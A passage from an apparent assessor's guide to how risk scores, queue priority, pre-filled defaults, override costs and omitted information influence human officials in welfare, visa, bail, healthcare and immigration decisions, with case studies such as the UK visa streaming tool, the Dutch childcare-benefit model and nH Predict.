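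People can also narrow the racial gap an algorithm would produce. In Allegheny County, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward was 9%, compared with 20% if the algorithm had decided alone. Screeners therefore did not simply follow the tool. Because this compares them with the algorithm and not with screeners who had no score, it does not show whether the tool made their decisions more or less equal than before.

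Group effects are easy to overinterpret in small samples. In Dane County's interim data, Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky. Gender was not an input, so any effect would have come from how the court responded to the output. But the sample had only 400 women, 154 of them non-white. An assessor with numbers like these should report the difference and its uncertainty, and ask for more cases before calling it established.

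The basic check is to tabulate outcomes by both label and group. If officials approve 40% of "medium risk" applicants from one group and 25% from another, the label may carry more weight against the second group, or the files may differ in other ways. Comparing these rates with the rates in cases officials decided without seeing the label helps distinguish the two explanations.

### Signs in the screens and files

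These signs show where a score, label or flag could be affecting decisions.

| Sign | Why it matters | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Red, amber or green colouring | It makes the category more prominent than the number or the evidence | Whether staff can see the score and its margin of error, and what training says each colour means |
| A label that appears before the file | The person may read the evidence with a conclusion already in mind | Log times for the label, the file and the decision |
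| Outcomes that jump at a cut-off | People just either side have nearly the same score | Whether a different form, official or rule also applies from that point |
| Written reasons that repeat the label | The person may have adopted the category without assessing the case | Whether the reasons contain any fact that appears only in the file |
| A flag that needs a reason to clear | Unclear cases go against the affected person | Whether leaving the flag in place also needs a reason, and how long each choice takes |

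Colour is the weakest of these signs because none of the field studies above varied colour or wording. A jump at a cut-off is the strongest, provided nothing else changes there.

An official's written reason for a decision may only repeat the system's output, as in "Refused: high risk of overpayment". A reason such as "Refused: the March payslip shows £400 more than the claimant declared" records a fact that someone could check and the claimant could dispute. Even when the reason is sound, the label may have influenced the decision, since the official may have looked for that payslip only because of the label. The assessor should ask whether officials search unlabelled files as thoroughly.

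## Queue position, routing and escalation

Software that sorts work can determine when someone handles a case and which official gets it, before anyone has considered its merits. The queue a case arrives in often also affects how thoroughly the official searches the file. People usually defend such software by saying that it only sorts the work and that a person still decides every case. An assessor can test that defence by checking facts about the office.

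### When delay is the harm

People who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for a loan, called an advance, to live on until their first payment. Computer Weekly reports that the Department for Work and Pensions scores almost a million of these requests a year for fraud risk. An advance is useless once the first payment has arrived, so a long enough delay amounts to a refusal. A defendant who spends three weeks in jail waiting for a bail hearing has lost those weeks even if the judge then orders release. The assessor should find out when a decision stops being useful to the person, which can differ between applicants in the same queue.

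Queueing theory shows how much a low-priority label can delay a case. Suppose one caseworker handles cases that arrive at random and take an hour on average, with exponentially distributed times (many short cases and a few long ones). High-priority cases fill 40% of the caseworker's time and low-priority cases 50%, so the total load is 0.9. The caseworker finishes each case before starting another, takes the oldest high-priority case next, and takes a low-priority case only when no high-priority case is waiting.

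Let R be the average time a new arrival waits for the caseworker to finish the case in hand. The caseworker is busy 90% of the time, and with exponential times a case in progress has another hour to run on average, so R is 0.9 hours. The average waits before work starts are:

- High priority: R ÷ (1 − high-priority load) = 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 hours
- Low priority: R ÷ [(1 − high-priority load) × (1 − total load)] = 0.9 ÷ (0.6 × 0.1) = 15 hours
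- Everyone in order of arrival: R ÷ (1 − total load) = 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 hours

Sorting has moved waiting time from one group to the other, while the average wait across both classes is still 9 hours. This can be very beneficial if the labels are right, because an hour may matter far more in an urgent case.

An urgent case that the software wrongly labels low priority waits 15 hours on average instead of 1.5. A routine case wrongly labeled high priority waits 13.5 hours less, but the other cases together wait 13.5 hours longer. About 1 hour of that delay falls on high-priority cases and 12.5 on low-priority ones. Because the delay is spread over many cases, complaints are unlikely to reveal it.

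In this model, the low-priority wait is 1 ÷ (1 − total load) times the high-priority wait. It is twice as long at a load of 0.5, ten times as long at 0.9 and 20 times as long at 0.95. A label that hardly mattered when the office had spare staff can become decisive after a budget cut, with no change to the software. An assessor therefore needs to know how busy the office was while the contested case was waiting. The formulas give long-run averages and assume that old cases never move up the queue. Many offices move them up by rule, which limits the delay.

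### When capacity runs out first

The formulas fail when more work arrives than staff can ever do. Suppose a housing inspectorate receives 200 referrals a week and can make 40 inspections. The backlog grows by 160 a week until referrals expire or someone closes them. If inspectors take the 40 highest scores, the other 160 are in the same position as applicants far down a ranked list. Waiting doesn't help a referral ranked 150th, because another 200 arrive the next week. If the software mistakenly ranks a flat with a dangerous boiler 150th, the tenant gets no inspection, rather than a late one.

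Fixed capacity also matters when being selected is a burden. Rotterdam investigated on average the 1,000 "riskiest" welfare recipients a year, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023). When the number of investigations is fixed, a recipient's chance of facing one depends partly on who else is on the list. Someone whose circumstances haven't changed can enter the top 1,000 because people with higher scores have left welfare.

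### Scans and homes

Radiology provides unusually direct evidence about queue position because hospitals record when each scan arrives and when a radiologist reads it. *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence* (O'Neill et al., 2021) studied software that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. The hospital first showed the software's alerts in a pop-up window, then flagged the scans in the worklist, and finally moved flagged scans up the list. Neither the pop-up nor the flag had a detectable effect on waiting times. Once the software changed the order, the average wait, adjusted for queue length, was 12.0 minutes for flagged scans and 15.5 minutes for unflagged ones.

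Here the reordering shortened the wait, although a supplier might describe the mark as the advice and the reordering as mere workflow. The difference of three and a half minutes is small, and the study measured waiting time, not patients' health. The reduction was greatest for scans that doctors had ordered as routine, which would otherwise have waited behind everything else.

When software orders the reading queue, patients whose scans it wrongly treats as normal risk a longer wait. *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization Using Artificial Intelligence* (Baltruschat and colleagues, 2021) reports a simulation in which AI ordering cut the average time to a report for a collapsed lung from 80 minutes to 36. But the longest waits for that condition grew, because the software missed some cases and put them behind the others. A cap on how long any scan could wait shortened these longest waits.

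Housing for homeless people is usually so scarce that those given low priority may get none. Many US communities have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to score people's vulnerability. For single adults, the recommendation was permanent housing with support at a score of 8 or more, shorter-term help at 4 to 7, and no housing programme at 3 or less. In 2020, Allegheny County replaced the questionnaire with an algorithm that uses administrative records to predict harm.

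*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) compares housing decisions before and after a new score replaced the old questionnaire. The questionnaire tended to score white clients higher than Black clients, and white clients received housing services at a higher rate. Decisions followed the new score more closely than the old one, which suggests that the new score influenced who got help, although other things may have changed at the same time. The new scores were similar across racial groups, but the researchers found no evidence that the gap in services had shrunk. They attribute this partly to eligibility rules, such as those on chronic homelessness, and partly to a separate questionnaire that staff used for people whose records were poor. A fairer score may therefore leave outcomes unchanged when another rule also determines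 who gets help.

### How closer scrutiny confirms a flag

Escalation sends a case to closer scrutiny or a more senior person. Closer scrutiny finds more faults, which then seem to prove that the system was right to flag the case.

Suppose an office flags 1,000 claims by tossing a coin and leaves another 1,000 unflagged. Each group contains 100 faulty claims. Staff check the flagged claims thoroughly and find 90 of the faults; they glance at the others and find 20. The recorded fault rate is then 9% among flagged claims and 2% among the rest, so a worthless flag appears to identify claims that are four and a half times as risky. The same difference in checking will make a flag with some real value look better than it is. If the office trains its next model on these records, the model will learn whatever the flagged claims happened to have in common.

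A model with a high rate of false alarms can still select cases better than chance. Fortune's *Denmark renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reports an Amnesty International finding that 90% of the cases opened by one Danish welfare model didn't involve fraud. If random selection would have found fraud in 2% of cases, the model would be five times better than chance, although nine out of ten people it selected would still have been investigated unnecessarily. Making this comparison requires the fraud rate in a random sample that staff check equally thoroughly, and that figure is missing.

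### The UK visa streaming tool

From 2015 the Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red for risk. The best evidence comes from the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), who examined decisions in Croydon, south London. The table combines visit visa figures from ICIBI's *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, which covers January and February 2017, with the time the daily targets would allow in a working day of about 7.4 hours.

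| Rating | Applications | Visas issued | Target decisions per day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96% | 75 | 6 minutes |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81% | 35 | 13 minutes |
| Red | 6,421 | 49% | 25 | 18 minutes |

The way the office organised its work is stronger evidence of the tool's influence than the gap between the grant rates for green (96%) and red (49%) applications. The applications themselves differed, so the gap does not measure the tool's effect, and officers did not simply follow the rating, since they granted nearly half the red applications. But they had three times as long to find problems in a red application as in a green one, and managers had to review decisions that went against the rating but not those that matched it. When inspectors disputed some decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify those decisions. The inspector warned that the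 tool could become a "de facto decision-making tool".

By 2019 an officer needed a manager's approval to grant a visa application rated red, or to refuse one rated green when there was no adverse information, according to ICIBI's *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme*. In Sheffield, the rating also determined the grade of official who decided some applications, with more senior staff deciding those rated red. For African visitor visas, officers at Croydon approved 99.5% of applications rated green and 55% of those rated red. According to EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calls for greater transparency*, the inspector was confident that officers did not automatically refuse applications rated red, but less sure that they assessed every application rated green on its merits. The rating may therefore have had its largest effect on the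 people it helped, who would be unlikely to complain.

Refusals could also feed back into the ratings. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), the Home Office counted a refusal as an "adverse event" against the applicant's nationality. Enough adverse events could put that nationality on a list, and every application from it would then be rated red, which led to more refusals. This goes further than the coin-toss example, because the Home Office's own decision counted as evidence of risk even if the applicant had done nothing wrong.

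The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with Foxglove's support. The Home Office denied that it was discriminatory but stopped using it on 7 August 2020, before a hearing, so no court ruled on whether the ratings had influenced decisions. Staff in Croydon told inspectors that someone had temporarily deleted a question from the tool, which turned some applications from green to amber. Comparing their outcomes with those of similar applications from the weeks before might have helped to show whether the rating affected decisions independently of the merits of the case. An assessor should ask about such faults because staff may remember them only as a nuisance.

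### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

The Dutch tax authority adopted a risk model for childcare benefits in 2013. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model gave each application points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who received no information about why the score was high.

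The authority suspended payments as soon as it selected a parent for review. For a parent who couldn't pay for childcare without the benefit, the harm began before the review, and a correct decision months later couldn't undo it. During the review, a missing signature could be enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid, often tens of thousands of euros, and parents who asked what was wrong often got no answer. An unselected parent with the same missing signature could keep the money because nobody had reviewed their case.

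The model learned from past applications that the authority had classed as correct or incorrect, so it could reproduce earlier patterns of suspicion. The scandal led the government to resign in January 2021, and the data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for how it processed nationality data, as IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports. Some of the harm had other causes. Officials also selected people by hand, once investigating all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality after an alert about 120 to 150 of them, and the repayment rules were harsh regardless of how officials chose whom to check.

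### Sweden's random sample

A more recent case, from Sweden, includes a randomly selected comparison group, which the others lack. The country's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming for time off work with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analyses 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model selected 5,082 of the people investigated, and the agency chose the other 1,047 at random.

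In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select them. Women who had made no mistake were more than 1.7 times as likely to face an investigation as men who had made none. People with a foreign background were close to 2.5 times as likely to be selected as people with a Swedish background. An agency could defend the model by citing its hit rate, which was 1.2 times as high for people with a foreign background. However, among people who had done nothing wrong, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged.

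The score also affected the kind of investigation. The highest scores led automatically to "control investigations", which start from a suspicion of intent, while caseworkers who checked the random sample looked for days the agency had paid in error. A mistake that looked like carelessness in the random sample could therefore look like possible fraud in a high-scoring parent's file.

The agency argued that wrongly selecting someone for investigation did not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. This is true only if being investigated is not itself a disadvantage. In September 2025 the agency told Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case for that reason in its decision of 18 November, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*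 (2025), without ruling on whether the model was lawful.

### What Colorado and the EU draft exclude

Colorado's exclusion covers low-stakes or routine processes that "do not materially influence" eligibility, selection, denial, pay, pricing or access, and the Colorado General Assembly lists administrative routing, customer service triage and workflow management as examples. The better reading is that these processes qualify only when they meet that condition, so an assessor must still show whether a system called "triage" influenced who got the service. A company could argue that anything on the list is exempt by definition, but the condition would then have no effect on the listed processes.

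Delay is harder to bring under the Act, which mentions it in connection with prices and other terms but not in the main definition of a consequential decision. Someone who waited longer would have to argue that the wait affected their "access". Even then, the duty to explain an adverse outcome arises from a decision that denies, ends or materially restricts something, and a person still in the queue may have received no decision. A separate exclusion for tools that "solely" organise or route information for human review applies whether or not the tool influences the decision, but software that scores people for risk does more than route information. The exclusion for fraud prevention could still cover a system like Sweden's.

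The European Commission draft is stricter about emergency calls, which point 5(d) of the AI Act's Annex III covers. One example is software that listens to queued calls and alerts the call-taker to any that seem life-threatening. The call-taker decides what to do, but the Commission still classes the software as high-risk because it separates life-threatening calls from the rest. Software that sets the order of patients in an emergency department is high-risk too.

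Software that schedules medical appointments falls outside point 5(d). So does software that transcribes emergency calls, even when it picks out keywords, because the Commission considers that it does not evaluate the call. The distinction is small in practice, since a highlighted "not breathing" will influence a call-taker as surely as an alert would. The Commission's draft also excludes software that predicts healing times for managing hospital beds, although a wrong prediction could affect who gets a bed.

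### Testing the claim that a system only sorts the work

The claim holds if staff decide every case before delay does harm, and if every class of case gets the same time, evidence requirements and approval rules. The official should also be unable to infer the rating from the queue. The DWP mixed high-scoring and low-scoring cases to try to meet this last condition. The visa tool fails the conditions on time and approval, and the Dutch model fails because people's payments stopped when it selected them.

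Evidence demands are easy to overlook because each request seems reasonable. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, some UK councils use risk scores to set how much proof a benefit claimant must provide. A claimant with a low score may only have to send copies of documents, while one with a high score may have to provide originals, answer phone calls and accept a home visit. Two equally entitled claimants can then get different results because one is asked for an original tenancy agreement and has lost it. The council would record missing evidence as the reason for refusal, and the file might not mention the score.

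| Sign | What to compare | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| One class waits longer | Typical and longest waits before work starts, by class, in equally busy weeks | The office received the documents later |
| Cases expire or close unseen | Closures with no record that anyone opened the file, by class | The person withdrew |
| One class must prove more | Documents, interviews and visits per case, by class | A law requires that proof for that type of claim |
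| One class gets different officials or approvals | Grade of official, daily targets and sign-off rules | Some cases need specialist knowledge |
| Recorded faults cluster in flagged cases | Fault rate in a random sample of unflagged cases, after a full check | The flag really does find riskier cases |

The last comparison takes the most work, but it is the only one that can show whether a flag's apparent success comes from the extra scrutiny. Staff should check the sampled cases as thoroughly as flagged ones, without knowing which are which. The sample also has to be large enough to give a useful estimate. If the true fault rate is 5%, a sample of 100 cases will typically give an estimate within about four percentage points of it, which is too imprecise to distinguish a nearly faultless group from one with a serious problem. With 400 cases, the margin falls to about two points. An office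 that can't spare the staff for this check has no sound basis for saying that its unflagged cases are safe.

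## Default options and the cost of overriding them

A default option is the result that follows if the decision-maker changes nothing, such as an answer the software has filled in before an official opens the case. In the hiring case, a recruiter who wants to keep an applicant whom the system labelled weak has to change the pre-selected "reject". The default can therefore influence a recruiter who ignores the score behind it.

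Defaults in decision software take several forms:

- **A pre-ticked result.** The official confirms it with one click.
- **A pre-filled amount**, such as a credit limit or a monthly repayment. It also works as an anchor, because an official who changes the figure may still stay near it.
- **A draft letter.** If the system has written a refusal, an official who wants to approve must write a different letter.
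- **Automatic approval or refusal after a deadline.** The result takes effect even if nobody opens the file.

Automatic refusal at a deadline can determine the outcome of a large share of cases when staff are short. Suppose a licensing office receives 1,000 applications a month, has staff to review 600, and automatically refuses any application it hasn't decided within 30 days. It will refuse about 400 applications a month without anyone reading them, although its policy may state that officers decide every case they review.

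### Why people keep the default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) draws on three accounts of why people keep defaults, and more than one can apply at once.

The simplest explanation for why staff keep a default is that changing it takes more work. If so, they should keep it more often when changing it takes longer or when they are busier. The default should stop influencing their choice when keeping it and changing it take the same number of steps.

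People may also treat the default as advice from whoever designed the form. If so, its effect should depend on how much they trust the designer, and could persist even where changing the default takes one click. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the designer. Officials would likewise be expected to follow a default less if they learned that the supplier had chosen it arbitrarily.

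The remaining explanation is that people treat the default as the status quo and judge the alternatives as gains or losses from it. Losses usually weigh more heavily than gains, so people keep the default. If so, the effect should be stronger when an official reviews a benefit that is already being paid, and the default is to continue it, than when the same official decides a new claim.

### How large default effects are

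The best-known evidence comes from retirement saving at a large US company. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up for the savings plan. The company then began enrolling new staff automatically unless they opted out. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) reports that, among employees with 3 to 15 months of service, 37% of those hired before the change took part, against 86% of those hired after it. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period, but that alone made almost no difference to participation.

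The default also affected how much people saved. The company enrolled new staff at 3% of pay, and 76% of participants stayed at that rate, compared with about 11% of participants in the earlier group. Extra enrolment can't explain all of this, because Madrian and Shea estimated that about 12% of new staff contributed 3% but would otherwise have joined at a different rate. A default can therefore influence people who would have acted anyway. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%.

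Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68), or about 27 percentage points where people made a yes-or-no choice. These figures compare opposite defaults, such as opt-in and opt-out, so removing a default would probably change fewer choices. Results varied widely, with a statistically significant positive effect in 46 datasets, no significant effect in ten, and a significant negative effect in two.

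Defaults had larger effects in studies where they seemed to imply advice or to represent the status quo. The effort of opting out made no detectable difference, but the studies rarely varied it. Jachimowicz and colleagues contrast these studies with Chile, which replaced a tick-box for opting out of organ donation with a notarised statement. The finding on effort is therefore weak evidence about an office where changing the default takes several minutes.

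### The dispute over nudge research

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option available. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications on nudges and found an average effect of d = 0.43. That average will be too high if researchers publish results on successful nudges more often than on failed ones.

In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected the original average effect size for publication bias and got 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and the data hardly favoured either an effect or no effect. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for this group was 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one.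 Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also challenged the original average in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the corrected averages depend on the assumption that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished, since 91% of the published estimates are positive. But the same data would appear if most nudges had tiny positive effects and a few had large ones, and the correction models cannot distinguish these explanations. Replication Index estimates that 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again in an exact repeat.

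Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied, and accepted that some nudges may work even if the average effect is zero. The dispute is mostly about an average across very different interventions, which would be a poor guide to the effect of a single screen in one office. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that publication bias had inflated their own estimate, but warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. An assessor should not cite 27 points as the expected effect of a pre-ticked refusal.

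### Doctors and a pre-filled number

Professionals deciding about other people may behave differently from employees choosing a savings rate. Electronic prescribing is a good test, because the software often fills in the number of tablets and the doctor can type over it.

*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial covering 21,331 patients at 32 primary care clinics and four emergency departments in New York. At half of the sites, the software filled in 10 tablets for new opioid prescriptions. The other sites kept their existing settings, usually 30 tablets or a blank field.

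| | Prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with the new default | 38.3% | 54.1% | +15.8 points |
| Other sites | 28.4% | 36.0% | +7.6 points |

After adjustment for differences between sites, doctors and patients, the new default raised the share of small prescriptions by 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 9.2), moving about one prescription in 13 across the 10-tablet line. The average prescription shrank by 2.1 tablets. Typing a different number takes seconds, so effort probably explains little of the effect, which had not faded 6 to 18 months after the change.

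Without the other sites for comparison, the researchers would have credited the default with an increase about twice as large. Much of the other evidence lacks such a comparison. *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions* reports that average prescriptions after surgery were 35% smaller over the five years after a health system lowered its default. But the number of opioid prescriptions across Connecticut also fell by 20% between 2017 and 2021, so some of the reduction might have happened anyway. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, studied one emergency department that removed its default. They compared the four months before the change with the four months after it, so a wider decline might explain some of that reduction too.

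In the New York trial, doctors at the sites with the new default still prescribed more than 10 tablets in 46% of cases. Patients overall were no more likely to need a repeat prescription or emergency care. In an exploratory analysis, however, the new default increased repeat prescriptions among patients on more tightly controlled opioids, relative to other patients, so it may have left some of them with too little medication.

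### Kentucky's recommended default

Kentucky's 2011 bail reform made release without money bail the recommended default for defendants with a low or moderate risk score, and required judges who departed from it to give a reason. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that bail-setting changed significantly but that releases rose only a little, and that judges gradually returned to their earlier habits.

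The wider racial gap that Albright found in Kentucky arose because judges overrode the default with harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, according to Lee and colleagues' summary.

Automatic enrolment narrowed a racial gap in participation in the savings plan. Before it, 43% of white employees and 22% of Black employees took part. Afterwards, 88% and 81% did. The groups became more alike because everyone had the same default and few people left it. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges overrode the default often enough for their own choices to reopen a gap. An assessor should therefore count overrides by group and direction, even when the default treats everyone with the same score identically.

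### Override cost

Override cost is whatever an official must spend or risk to depart from the output. It's a separate feature from the default, since two offices can pre-tick the same answer while one makes it much harder to change. The cost usually takes one of these forms:

- **Extra clicks or screens**, which take time.
- **A mandatory reason**, which takes time and gives a manager something to criticise.
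- **A supervisor's approval**, which makes the official wait for someone else and defend the decision to them.
- **A target for agreement**, which can affect an official's pay or job even if overriding takes one click.

Suppose a benefits officer handles 120 cases in a seven-hour day. Accepting the system's result takes 5 seconds, and overriding it takes 4 minutes because the officer must complete a form. The table shows how much time that leaves for reading.

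| Overrides in the day | Time spent recording decisions | Time left to read each file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 minutes | 3 minutes 25 seconds |
| 12 | 57 minutes | 3 minutes 2 seconds |
| 30 | 2 hours 8 minutes | 2 minutes 26 seconds |
| 60 | 4 hours 5 minutes | 1 minute 28 seconds |
| 120 | 8 hours | None |

An officer who disagrees with half the results has less than half as much time to read each file as one who accepts them all. Officers who find many errors must therefore read faster, work late or let some errors stand. Colorado's adopted rules treat the reviewer's time as part of the evidence, and an assessor can use this calculation to check it.

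The cost also changes how sure an officer must be before overriding. Let p be the officer's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, V the number of minutes the officer would give up to avoid a wrong decision, and c the extra minutes an override takes. Overriding corrects a mistake with probability p and creates one with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile to the officer only if:

pV − (1 − p)V > c, which means p > ½ + c ÷ 2V

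If an override takes no extra time, the officer changes the result whenever it is more likely wrong than right. In the example, where c is about 3.9 minutes, an officer for whom V is 10 minutes needs to be about 70% sure that the result is wrong before changing it. If V is below 3.9 minutes, the officer will accept the result even when certain that it is wrong. Few people make this calculation deliberately, but it shows why the extra time matters most in doubtful cases and for staff under pressure.

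Accepting a system's recommendations takes almost no effort when a reviewer can confirm them in bulk. A complaint against the US insurer Cigna alleges that its PxDx system let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one claim a second (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). At that speed, a doctor could not have read each file while denying the claim.

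### nH Predict and a reported target

A system's screen doesn't show whether its users have a target for agreeing with it, as the dispute over nH Predict illustrates. The tool belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, which sells Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. nH Predict compares a patient leaving hospital with past patients to estimate how many days of care the patient will need.

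Potter relays a 2023 report by the health news outlet STAT that naviHealth set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day projection, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left staff almost no room for judgement. If it applied to an average, staff could offset a longer stay for one patient with a shorter stay for another, who would then have reason to complain.

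UnitedHealth Group describes the process differently in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), calling nH Predict a support tool for planning care. According to the memorandum, the company's roughly 2,000 care coordinators may approve coverage but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's clinical information individually and decides whether Medicare's criteria are met.

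This answers the claim that software issued the denials, but the estimate may still have influenced which cases reached a physician. A coordinator under pressure to match the projection could refer a patient on the projected last day instead of approving another week. Only a referred patient can receive a denial, though the physician might still approve the stay. An assessor could check whether referrals cluster around the projected date among patients recovering at different speeds, and how often physicians then denied coverage.

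Potter traces the often-quoted 90% error rate for the tool to the complaint, which alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. If 10,000 patients received denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure can't be applied to the other 9,980.

The lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that in February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. The central issue is whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

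The court later ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents discussing nH Predict, along with performance and pay records for coordinators and physicians, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Those staff records could show whether the reported target existed and what happened to people who missed it. UnitedHealth Group denied the main allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, and noted that the court had not certified a class. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and set about 6 December 2027 as the trial-ready date. No court has yet found that the tool determined anyone's coverage.

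### When a harder override is justified

An office may have good reasons to make overrides harder. Having to think of a reason and write it down can stop an official from making a careless decision or doing a favour for a friend. The record also lets a manager notice when one official overrides lenient defaults mostly for one group. In Kentucky, though, judges who had to give a reason still departed from the default unequally. A reason such as "flight risk" can easily be written about any defendant, so the requirement does little unless someone reads and compares the reasons.

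Approval rules don't always suppress disagreement either, as the Allegheny County call screeners showed.

Which decisions require extra work matters as much as how much work they require. If officials must give a reason for refusing a benefit but not for granting it, the extra work protects claimants. If they must give a reason only when they depart from the software, it favors the software's result, even when that result is wrong. An office can avoid this and keep the benefits of written reasons by requiring a short one for every decision. In the example of 120 cases, a 30-second note on each would take an hour a day and leave three minutes to read each file.

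### Signs of a default that holds too firmly

An assessor should go through both paths on an ordinary user's account and then compare them with the logs.

| Sign | What to record | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting and overriding need different actions | Clicks, screens, required text and approvals for each result | The law requires more information for one result |
| Overriding takes much longer | Typical time from choosing a result to saving it, separate from reading time | Officials override mainly in complicated cases |
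| Officials confirm many cases within a minute | Number of cases per confirmation, and when someone last opened each file | They read the files earlier |
| Cases close at a deadline with no action | Closures by the system account, by result | Applicants withdrew |
| Staff appraisals mention agreement or projected results | Targets, bonus rules, dashboards and disciplinary records | The target measures accuracy against an independent check |
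| Acceptance changes when the default changes | Share choosing each result before and after, in affected and unaffected teams | Caseload or policy changed at the same time |

A change of default is the most informative of these events, and software updates often cause one without anyone planning a test. In the hiring case, suppose an update removes the pre-selected "reject" for one team. Its recruiters had rejected 95% of weak applicants and now reject 85%, while a team that kept the pre-selection stays at 95%. If the two teams receive similar applicants, the pre-selection probably caused about 10 rejections per 100 weak applicants. The label and the summary, which the update left in place, may still have influenced the remaining 85.

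## Omitted, hidden and summarised information

Omission is the hardest feature for an assessor to find, because an official cannot weigh a document that the software left out. Scores and pre-ticked answers are on the screen, where the official can disagree with them or change them. A recruiter who read only a three-line summary may sincerely report that she judged the applicant herself. Her account will match the log, which records a decision, a reason and perhaps several minutes of reading.

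Someone misled by an omission may still be reasoning soundly. Suppose a benefits officer knows that one in five claims of a certain type contains an overpayment (odds of 1 to 4). The screen shows two independent facts about a claim, each twice as common in overpaid claims as in correct ones. Together they quadruple the odds to 4 to 4, a probability of 50%. The file also contains two facts that the screen omits, each half as common in overpaid claims as in correct ones, and these would bring the probability back to 20%. The officer is right to be suspicious on the evidence she has. She needs to know what the software leaves out. Training her to resist automation bias wouldn't help, because she isn't deferring to the software.

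### Four forms of omission

| Form | How it could look in the hiring case | How to find what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out cases or documents | The software drops a scanned certificate that it can't read | Compare the items the applicant sent with the items on the screen |
| Withholding an option | Recruiters can choose "reject" or "interview" but not "ask for more information" | Compare the menu with what the employer's policy allows |
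| Showing evidence for one side | The screen lists the reasons for a "weak" label but no strengths | Check whether the screen has any place for contrary evidence |
| Compressing a file into a summary | Three lines stand in for a CV and a cover letter | Read the saved summary beside the file |

The harm each form can do depends on whether the person can recover the missing information. A file that recruiters leave unread because it ranks low is still in the list. Officials may know from training about an option the menu omits. The file behind a summary can often be opened with one click, so the effect depends on how often people open it. A dropped document is worse because the reader has no reason to look for it.

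### The tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a risk assessment tool since 2013 to help officers decide whom to detain during immigration proceedings. The tool could originally recommend release without bond, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor, according to *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Hellerstein, 2020), a federal judge's ruling on ICE's New York office. The plaintiffs alleged that ICE removed the option to recommend release on bond in 2015.

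On 5 June 2017 ICE also removed the recommendation to release. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* quotes the Department of Homeland Security's explanation that the change aligned the tool with an executive order on immigration enforcement.

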